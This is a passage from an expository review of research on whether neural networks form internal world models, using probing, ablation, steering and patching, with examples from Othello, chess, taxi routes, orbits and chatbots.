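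The same-state test is strict, because a single disagreement among thirty sampled continuations fails the pair. To check whether the models had the right map and only made occasional errors, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes. The random-walk model's map included impossible streets and flyovers. When they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to Manhattan, so random errors alone would not have produced the model's map.

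### Forcing a chess model into an illegal move

The 1% threshold in the taxi tests is somewhat arbitrary. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid it by requiring only that a model always choose a legal move. They call such a model sound. To refute soundness, it is enough to find one legal game after which the model makes an illegal move.

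Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves, using six collections of games and four training methods. The collections held either random legal games or games played by people and chess engines. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had each model play black against an adversary that makes only legal moves, starting from 1,000 ten-move openings in the model's training data. The strongest version of the adversary plays the move after which the model gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

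The table gives the percentage of games in which the model eventually made an illegal move, for two models with ordinary next-token training. The last column gives the result for one of these models after an unfamiliar opening of 30 random legal moves by each player.

| How white chose its moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games | Human games, unfamiliar opening |
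|---|---|---|---|
| the model's own favourite legal move | 17.2 | 28.7 | 35.1 |
| a random legal move | 67.3 | 10.7 | 49.5 |
| the move most likely to draw an illegal reply | 97.2 | about 39 | 86.4 |

None of the 24 models was sound, though larger training sets made them harder to defeat. The last column suggests that models trained on large collections of skilled games initially seemed fairly robust because they stayed in familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity argue that such models learn to predict good moves, not merely legal ones, and so tend to return to the kinds of game they were trained on. They conclude that the model trained on human games does not capture the abstract rules by which one position leads to another.

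That is a reasonable conclusion about a complete set of rules. The 97.2% is easy to overinterpret, though, because the adversary could inspect the model's probabilities before every move and needed only one error per game. A model could represent the board accurately in most positions and still do badly. Balogh and Jelasity also found that many models became extremely unreliable once a game exceeded the 150 moves allowed in training, and they infer that the models lack a representation of the board that is independent of the game's length. The cause may be more mundane, since networks of this design learn a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, and training never adjusts the numbers for positions it does not reach.

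### From orbits to the law of gravitation

Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict where they would go. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation in the true positions.

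Vafa and colleagues tested the model's inductive bias, meaning how it generalises from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. The researchers created 100 small datasets, each of which labelled points on various orbits with the value of a simple function of those quantities. They trained the model further on each dataset separately and looked at its predictions for other orbits. A model that had organised its knowledge around the Newtonian quantities should give similar predictions for systems in similar states. This model often gave different predictions for very similar states, and similar predictions for very different ones.

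They also trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. In five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve distance at all. A simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

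A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the comparison looks unfair to a transformer that received only paths. Vafa and colleagues largely addressed this problem by including two labelled observations from every test orbit in the extra training data, so that only the distance changed within an orbit. They also repeated the broader test with pairs of bodies of similar mass, again with two labelled observations per orbit, and the results were still poor. They conclude that the model behaves as if it had developed separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

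In a follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to more specific causes. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly. They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the context to keep small errors from building up, and probed the activations. When the context held 100 earlier positions, the probes recovered the parameters of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. When it held only two, R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

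Liu and colleagues call these a Keplerian and a Newtonian model, though the second label overstates what that model needs to have learned. In their data the sun's mass never changes, so the force on a planet of a given mass depends only on the planet's current position, and a network can compute it without having anything like a general law. The Keplerian models, which were given more positions, made more accurate long-range predictions. They represented the ellipse, which is a legitimate latent feature but not the one the original test was designed to detect.

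### Gaps between producing, explaining and knowing

Vafa and colleagues (2025) also gave three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path and ten force values, and asked them to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. All three models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so they had to recognise that the law was relevant as well as apply it.

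*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested for such gaps directly by comparing how well models and people produced texts or images with how well they answered questions about them. The models of that time often equalled or surpassed people at producing, but did worse than people at choosing the right answer from several options or answering questions about what they had just produced. We generally expect people to find understanding easier than producing, just as it is easier to follow a good proof than to write one.

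*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but often failed to recognise or produce examples of them. One model explained an alternating rhyme scheme, then supplied a line that did not rhyme. A teacher can usually assume that a pupil who defines a concept well can also apply it, because people's misunderstandings follow familiar patterns. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams designed for people are valid tests of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do. A correct definition is therefore decent evidence that a model can define the concept, but much weaker evidence that it uses one internal state both to define the concept and to apply it.

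Outputs can also understate what a network contains. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) compared how well two methods ranked correct answers to factual questions above incorrect ones in three language models. One method used the probabilities the model gave to the answers, and the other used a probe of its activations. The probe did better, by a relative 40% on average. In some cases it ranked the correct answer above every alternative, yet the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Because the probe learned from labelled answers, its success is evidence that the activations contain the information, not that the model could use it.

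The chess models show the same pattern. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the position of every piece from the last layer. They then examined games in which an adversary tried to make the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible and the model eventually made an illegal move. For the model trained on ten million random games, only 14% of these moves were legal on the board the probe read out. In the other 86% of cases, the activations contained enough information to rule the move out, but the model still played it. Similarly, for the taxi model trained on shortest routes, a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, even though the model scored only 0.10 on the same-state test.

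### What a pass or a failure rules out

Failing one of these broad tests is good evidence that a network lacks a complete representation that it uses consistently, but the network may still represent something relevant. Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained it to output the whole board. The boards it produced often had some wrong squares but allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the true board. The researchers suggest that such networks group together boards that permit the same moves. This representation would be partial, with enough detail for the network's original task but too little for some others.

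In their own results, a transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 on the measure of whether different histories of the same board receive the same answer, and one with no previous training scored 0.71. But when both were then trained to judge which player had more pieces on the board, the first reached 95.6% accuracy and the second 75.4%. The first had evidently learned something useful about the board from the moves, even though it failed the test.

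Passing a test is more informative when the test excludes more mechanisms. In the 2024 study, a transformer trained on synthetic Othello games scored 0.98 on the same-state test and 1.00 on the different-state test. Neither a random guesser nor a table of separate histories could achieve both scores, but many other mechanisms could. In the game with two columns, one program might store the number of disks in each column, another the number of free spaces, and a third the total number of moves and the difference between the columns. A fourth might store nothing between moves and recount the entire history each time. All four accept the same continuations after every history, so testing outputs could not reveal which of them a network resembles.

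## What can be decoded from activations

The usual tool for looking inside a network is a probe. Researchers run thousands of inputs through the network and save the activations at one layer, often at the last token. They label each input with the feature of interest, such as the reviewer's mood. Then, without changing the network, they fit a simple classifier or regression to predict the label from the activations. They score it on inputs not used for fitting.

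The usual score for a probe is accuracy for categories and R² for quantities such as latitude. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the variance of the target, so a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. We can't tell from the score alone. The probe may have learned the task from its labelled examples. The feature may be easy to read from the input words, in which case any representation that preserved those words would score as well. Or the information may be present without affecting the output, like the posterior in the lookup table with a calculator attached. Belinkov notes that probes can decode a good deal even from untrained networks with random weights.

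### Early controls

Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), addressed the worry that a probe might learn the task itself, so that its accuracy wouldn't show what the activations encode. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a part-of-speech probe could succeed by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without any information about the word's role in the sentence. In a control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and train the same kind of probe on those labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes (weighted sums of the activations) were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective, which is one reason linear probes became the usual choice.

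Random labels are an imperfect control because each word always gets the same label, so activations that identify the word also carry information about its label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other evidence suggested that this probe learned the least by itself.

A random control also doesn't show how much a probe could learn from the input alone. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, shuffled the correct answers among its inputs and trained probes on the result. This measures how well a probe can fit arbitrary answers. But shuffling also breaks any link between the spelling of a place name and its location, so the control can't show whether spelling would have been enough to predict the location. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),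 a survey, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, which is more than selectivity can show.

A control for a probe has to rule out the specific shortcut the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper compares its probes with versions trained on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat the shuffled-label versions.

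Another approach is to train one probe on the activations and another on a simpler description of the input, such as the words themselves, and compare them. Subtracting one score from the other can mislead. If activations contained parts of speech only for ambiguous words, a probe of them would score lower than a probe of the words, because most words are unambiguous, even though the activations contain exactly the information the words lack. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) instead trains one probe on the simple description and another on the description and the activations together, then measures how much the activations improve the score. Earlier comparisons had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The new method showed that only the information already available from the single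 word faded, while the information that depends on context lasted into much deeper layers.

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the property that a probe reads. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, another language model, and measured how its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy that explains how this can happen. They trained networks on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to read it from the networks' activations.

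### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The preprint is the unreviewed work of one independent researcher, but much of it is simple to follow and check. Let T be the feature that the probe predicts, I the full input, and O some restricted part or simple description of the input that the researcher chooses in advance. Then

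floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known, and E averages it over inputs. The floor is therefore the best R² anyone could reach from O alone, and the ceiling is the best anyone could reach from the whole input. The difference between them is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

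U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This level is called the floor because a score must exceed it to be evidence of anything beyond O, though a poor probe can still score below it.

The invented reviewers show why the raw score is not enough. Coding a good mood as 1 and a bad mood as 0 gives mood a variance of 0.25. When mood determines the choice of words, one word moves the posterior probability of a good mood to 0.8 or 0.2. The remaining variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the best possible R² is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. If O is the latest word, the floor and ceiling are both 0.36, so no score can show that a network has done more than keep the word.

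For the reviewers whose mood shows only in how often they repeat the previous word's sentiment, the posterior after two words is again 0.8 or 0.2, so the ceiling is again 0.36. But the latest word alone contains no information about the mood, so the floor is 0. A probe that scores 0.36 here has recovered all the information about the mood that the two words contain.

### A falling score with a steady representation

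Garg tested the method on small transformers that perform meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several studies of the same question. Each simulated study reports an estimated effect and a sampling variance, σᵢ², which is larger for small or noisy studies. The true effect also differs from study to study, with a variance τ² that the transformer never receives. The correct weight for a study is

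wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

The transformer's task is to estimate the overall effect across studies. To do this well, it has to infer τ², the variance in true effects between studies, from how widely the reported effects scatter, because all the studies deserve similar weight when τ² is large, while the precise ones should get most of the weight when it is small.

The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. O contained only the sampling variances, while I also contained the reported effects. Because Garg wrote the simulation, numerical integration gives the exact floor and ceiling. The second row of the table comes from data with much noisier studies than those in training.

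| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | Share of headroom, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| like the training data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

For the first row, U = (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.63/0.81, or 0.78. For the second, it is 0.31/0.38, or 0.82. The probe recovered about the same share of the headroom in both rows, but the headroom was much smaller in the second. Someone comparing only the raw scores would wrongly conclude that the representation got much worse. Conditional probing would have been misleading too. With linear probes throughout, the gain from adding the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31, because that method accounts for a floor but not a ceiling.

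Headroom can vanish in two ways, and noisier studies contribute to both. If the sampling variances are very large, adding τ² hardly changes the weights, so the variances alone predict the target and the floor rises towards the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. The second way is weak identification, where the target may still depend on the latent feature, but the feature can no longer be inferred from the evidence, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. Here the floor rose by only 0.08 while the ceiling fell by 0.35. Most of the loss therefore came from weak identification, as the noise hid the scatter needed to infer τ².

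Although U stayed steady, the transformer's prediction error rose at least twelvefold on the noisier data. The error was within 3% of that of an ideal statistician who knows τ² on familiar data, but more than twice the statistician's on the noisier data. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the transformer has to infer τ², but Garg did not calculate how much. The activations continued to reflect the available information, but the later computation may have used it badly.

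Similar results can also look different when their floors differ. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. The floor was the score from measurement depth alone. The probe scored 0.81 against a floor of 0.60 in one dataset, and 0.57 against a floor of 0.13 in another. It gained 57% of the headroom in the first and 52% in the second.

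### Places and dates

Nobody can calculate the exact reference points for a published language-model probe. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only make U too low. Garg estimates the floor by training ordinary classifiers and regressions on counts of short letter sequences and, for longer texts, words. These counts preserve most of the information in the text, so this floor differs slightly from the exact one. It measures how much of the feature can be learned from the text with only the probe's training examples. Anything above it comes from the language model, through knowledge acquired in training or computation on the input. The values of U are approximate because a better text classifier would raise the floor.

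Garg re-examined four sets of probes. One set read the board from a network that plays Othello, and the other three read features from versions of Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. They collected three sets of place names: about 40,000 from around the world, 30,000 from the United States and 20,000 from New York City. They ran each name through the models and probed the activations at its last token. They also used probes to predict the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. More flexible probes did hardly any better than linear ones. The table compares the published scores for the largest model with Garg's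 baseline scores from spelling.

| Names | Floor from spelling | Probe R² | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| places, world | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| places, United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| places, New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Spelling predicts location surprisingly well, partly because many of the names contain clues, such as "Iowa's Dallas County" in the US list. The probes did much better than spelling at world and national scale, but not within New York City. There, the spelling floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the largest model's score of 0.36, and the smallest model scored only 0.22. Gurnee and Tegmark took the largest model's advantage in New York as a hint that big enough models could form detailed maps of individual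 cities, but it could equally mean that larger models make better use of borough names and street numbers.

A probe can score well above the floor without showing what the model represents. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might only record which country each place is in. A probe could then learn each country's coordinates from its training labels and put each place at the centre of its country. This would produce a good map of the world, but the geometry would come from the probe.

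To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured a place's error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no places from the country being tested. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model has spatial coordinates of its own, which the probe must learn to convert into latitude and longitude. When they left out whole boroughs of New York, error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from guessing, which agrees with the floor.

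### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a single direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. They used sets of short, templated statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). Other sets negated the statements with "not". Their probe measures how far a new statement's activations lie along the line from the average activations for false statements to the average for true ones.

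Another possible explanation is that a language model represents how probable a text is, and that true statements tend to be more probable. The negated statements help to separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. A probe that tracked probability would therefore misclassify many negated statements.

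Garg's text classifier was close to chance on most of these sets, but it reached 99% on "larger than" and 97% on "smaller than". The words for the numbers almost determine the answer, since a high first number makes "x is larger than y" likely to be true whatever y is, so training and testing a probe on either set shows almost nothing. Transfer to another set is a better test, because wording learned from one set is usually useless on another. The next table gives the accuracy of the text classifier and of the published probes on the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

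| Trained on | Tested on | Text classifier | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| cities, plain and negated | Spanish words, negated | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| cities, plain | cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The results in the top two rows are impressive. A probe trained only on comparisons of numbers can classify translations from Spanish as right or wrong, with U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94, so whatever it detects is at least very general.

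In the bottom two rows, the text classifier falls below chance because its cues reverse: the number words that make "larger than" true make "smaller than" false. U is not meaningful with such a floor, but the probes also did badly. The largest model's probe, trained on plain statements about cities, scored below chance on the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent close association, as between Beijing and China, as well as truth. Association goes with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones, so a probe trained only on plain statements can easily learn association instead of truth. Training on both kinds of statement prevents this.

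The evidence for a general truth direction is therefore good, but a probe will find it only if its training examples rule out simpler features. Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the activations and made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions from their simple difference of averages influenced the output more than directions from other probes that classified equally well.

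### The user of a chatbot

A chatbot may adapt its answers to the kind of person it seems to be talking to, and this feature is much more like the reviewer's mood. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed a chat version of Llama 2 for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They could not find enough real conversations with labelled users, so they asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 itself to invent conversations in which the user had a given attribute, and to make sure that the conversation reflected it.

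Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. Reading probes used the activations after the researchers had started a sentence for the chatbot with "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute. Control probes, which are unrelated to control tasks, used the activations at the end of the user's last message. Accuracy generally increased in later layers, so Chen and colleagues inferred that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. The table compares their results with those of the text classifier that Garg trained on the same conversations.

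| Attribute | Text classifier | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe's accuracy lies within the text classifier's 95% confidence interval, and every control probe scored below the classifier. The classifier achieved its accuracy from the user's messages alone. When it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama 2's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the cues were habits of the model that wrote the dialogue. These accuracies can't show whether the chatbot represents its user, because the wording makes the attribute so plain that even a perfect internal model of the user could hardly have scored higher.

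Chen and colleagues also tried the probes on 19 real people, who reported their age, gender and education. After six turns of conversation, the probes were right 78% of the time on average. This is weak evidence that the probes work on real people. All 19 had at least a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a program that always answered "adult, college-educated, female" would probably have been right about 86% of the time.

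The steering experiment is the more telling part of the study. While the chatbot wrote its answer, the researchers added a fixed vector, made of a probe's weights, to its activations in ten of the middle and later layers. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, steered towards opposite values, and the researchers had GPT-4 judge which answer belonged to which kind of user. Guessing would succeed half the time.

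| Vector taken from | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| control probe | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| reading probe | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |

Some of the effects of steering were unexpected. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers steered it towards treating the user as having low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights. The probes that were slightly more accurate at reading user attributes were slightly less effective for steering, so here too a probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of its effect on the output.

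As with the sentiment neuron, this shows that the directions can change the output, but not that the chatbot relies on them when nobody intervenes. A vector that simply made the text sound wealthier or younger might pass the same test. One participant's experience is slightly stronger evidence that the chatbot does rely on them. The dashboard wrongly showed him as a woman, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, although he had not mentioned his gender. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, where the probe was wrong about the person but right about how the chatbot was treating them. These cases are only suggestive, because a text classifier might have made the same mistake from the same words, but they are better evidence than cases where the probe and the chatbot are both right.

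## What happens when activations are changed

Even an accurate probe cannot show that later layers use the information it decodes. Researchers usually test this with ablation, steering or patching. These interventions support different conclusions, and the differences are easy to check by hand in the example of the invented reviewers.

### Three ways to intervene

Ablation removes the information in a chosen state of the network by overwriting it with a value that does not depend on the input. Experimenters run the network twice on the same input, first normally and then with the state overwritten, and compare the outputs. If overwriting the state makes the outputs worse across many inputs, the network needed that state to do well on them.

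The effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value. After one positive word, the calculator stores a posterior of 0.8 and forecasts 0.68. Replacing the posterior with 0.5, its average over all reviews, lowers the forecast to 0.5, which is the best possible forecast without information about the mood. Replacing it with zero, a common choice in real experiments, lowers the forecast to 0.2. Here zero means certainty that the mood is bad, so the ablation adds false information instead of just removing information. An ablation can also leave the output unchanged even though the network uses the state, if a copy elsewhere is used instead.

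Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations. Experimenters often take the vector from a probe's weights or compute it by subtracting the average activations for inputs without a feature from the average for inputs with it. They multiply the vector by a chosen strength, add it at one or more layers and check how the output changes, for instance whether the text becomes angrier. Success shows that the change is enough to shift the output, but not that the network normally relies on the vector's direction.

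Patching replaces an activation with one from another real run. Experimenters run the network on a source input and save a state, then run it on a base input and overwrite the corresponding state with the saved one. They replace only part of a layer's state because overwriting all of it is uninformative: the remaining layers will then produce the source's output regardless of what the network is computing.

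For the reviewers whose mood shows only in how often they repeat the previous word's sentiment, a program that forecasts the next word has to store both p, the posterior probability of a good mood, and the sentiment of the last word. Its probability for a positive next word is 0.2 + 0.6p after a positive word and 0.8 − 0.6p after a negative one. In this example, the base is "lovely, flimsy" and the source is "lovely, lovely".

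| Run | p | Last word | Probability that the next word is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | 0.2 | negative | 0.68 |
| source | 0.8 | positive | 0.68 |
| base with the source's p | 0.8 | negative | 0.32 |

The hypothesis that the patched state holds the posterior predicts the result of 0.32. Neither original run gave this value, so the patch did not simply carry over the source's output.

Researchers call the general version of this idea causal abstraction. They write a simple algorithm and match each of its variables to part of the network's activations. They then patch one of those parts, make the corresponding change to the variable in the algorithm, and count how often the two outputs agree. If the outputs agree for nearly every pair of inputs, those activations play the same causal role in the network as the variable does in the algorithm.

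With any of these methods, as in Harding's use test, the output should change in the specific way we would predict from the state's supposed content. Board games suit such experiments because their rules determine exactly what should follow from a different position.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Players take turns placing a disc so that at least one of the opponent's discs is trapped in a straight line between the new disc and another of their own. Every trapped disc then changes colour. A list of moves contains only the squares where players placed their discs. The colours are latent, since a disc can change colour many times after its square appears in the list.

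In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such lists. Each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary token, so the input did not indicate which squares are neighbours. One version learned from championship games, drawn from a collection of about 140,000, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, the most probable next move was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version and 0.01% for the random-game version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Removing a quarter of the possible lines of play from the training data raised the random-game version's error rate only to 0.02%, so memorising games cannot explain the result.

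They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. On the random-game version, linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%. These probes were still wrong about 25% of the time on the untrained network, which suggests that they were not working out the board by themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT encodes the board, but in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

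### Editing the board

In Othello, the effect of changing a disc depends on the discs around it. Suppose black is to move and a line of squares runs empty, white, black. Black may play on the empty square, because that traps the white disc. Changing the white disc to black would leave nothing to trap in that line, so the move would be illegal unless another line allowed it. But if the line runs empty, white, white, changing the far disc to black makes the move legal.

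To change one disc in the network's representation of the board, Li and colleagues calculated how a small change in each activation at the latest move would affect the probe's output. They then adjusted those activations step by step until the output matched the altered board. An edit at a single layer did not last, because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. In one example, the output of the next layer's probe went back to the original colour. The researchers got the best results by repeating the edit at five successive layers, ending with the last.

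To score the result, they took the N moves with the highest probabilities, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They counted each illegal move in this list, and each legal move missing from it, as an error. In 1,000 test positions where the edited board could arise in a real game, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at least 94% of these positions had no errors.

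Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach. The model averaged 0.06 errors with these edits, against 2.59 without them. This result is hard to explain with a lookup table, because no game in the training data could have included such a board. The later layers seem to apply something close to the rules of Othello to whatever board the activations encode.

Li and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time to see how much each affected a single predicted move. In the random-game version, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship version, many others mattered too, which makes sense because experts also choose moves for strategic reasons.

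### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the conclusion about linear probes in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes of the same network reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for black and white labels.

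"Mine" means black on black's turns and white on white's. To recover the colour, a probe would have to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do, just as it cannot tell whether two words agree in sentiment. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a distinction that seems natural to an experimenter may not be the one a network uses. In hindsight, representing ownership is more sensible than representing colour, since the rules are the same for both players.

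Garg has since calculated a baseline for how much of the board a classifier could predict using only which player originally placed each disc, without working out any flips.

| Labels | Floor from disc placement | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| mine, yours, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The linear black-and-white probe scored lower than a record of who placed each disc, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks changes in colour. The probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered 92% of the headroom (calculated from the unrounded scores). If both probes had been compared only with chance, which is about 0.46, the black-and-white probe would have seemed to find much of the board.

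The new labels also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues simply added the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. They scored errors as before:

| Edit | No intervention | Step-by-step edit with the flexible probe | Adding a linear probe's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The vector for a given square and owner is the same in every game, but which moves it should make legal or illegal depends on the rest of the board. A vector that only raised the scores of certain moves could not produce the right changes across many positions. The network must be combining the edited square with what its activations encode about the other squares, which makes the Othello result much stronger than the steering of the chatbot.

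Part of the ordinary computation can also be observed without intervention. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions. In the first layer of Othello-GPT, they copy information about which squares have already been played, and their output points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction. Accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rises from 76.8% before these heads to 98.9% after them. Some heads use only the current player's moves and others only the opponent's, which is what a network that works with "mine" and "yours" would need.

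### Several games in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of two games. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear, and the starting position and the rule for legal moves also differ. The same list of moves may be legal in two games but lead to different boards, so the network has to infer which game the list comes from, much as it would infer a reviewer's mood from a review.

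The best forecast is again an average of each possible game's predictions, weighted by the posterior. Suppose the moves so far fit two games equally well. One game now allows eight moves, the other allows ten, and seven moves are legal in both. Every legal move is equally likely in the training games, so each shared move should have a probability of 0.5/8 + 0.5/10 = 0.1125. A move legal only in the first game should have a probability of 0.0625, and a move legal only in the second should have 0.05.

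Chawla and colleagues trained a linear probe for the board of each game. Editing one game's board with vectors from the other game's probe worked nearly as well as using the matching vectors. It worked even for the variant with disappearing discs, whose directions differed noticeably from those for standard Othello. The network evidently does not keep two separate boards in unrelated parts of its activations. They also found a state in the middle layers that identifies the game. Steering it changed which rules the network applied to a list that fits both games, while a matched control did not.

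Their last variant keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles the names of the squares. The directions for the two boards look unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. After the best rotation the similarity is 0.98, against 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. The researchers fitted a single rotation to activations from all layers, then applied it at one layer while the network read ordinary move lists. At every layer but the last, this made the network predict the right moves almost perfectly in the scrambled vocabulary. Without the rotation, its predictions of those moves were much worse than uniform guessing.

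### A board and a collection of local rules

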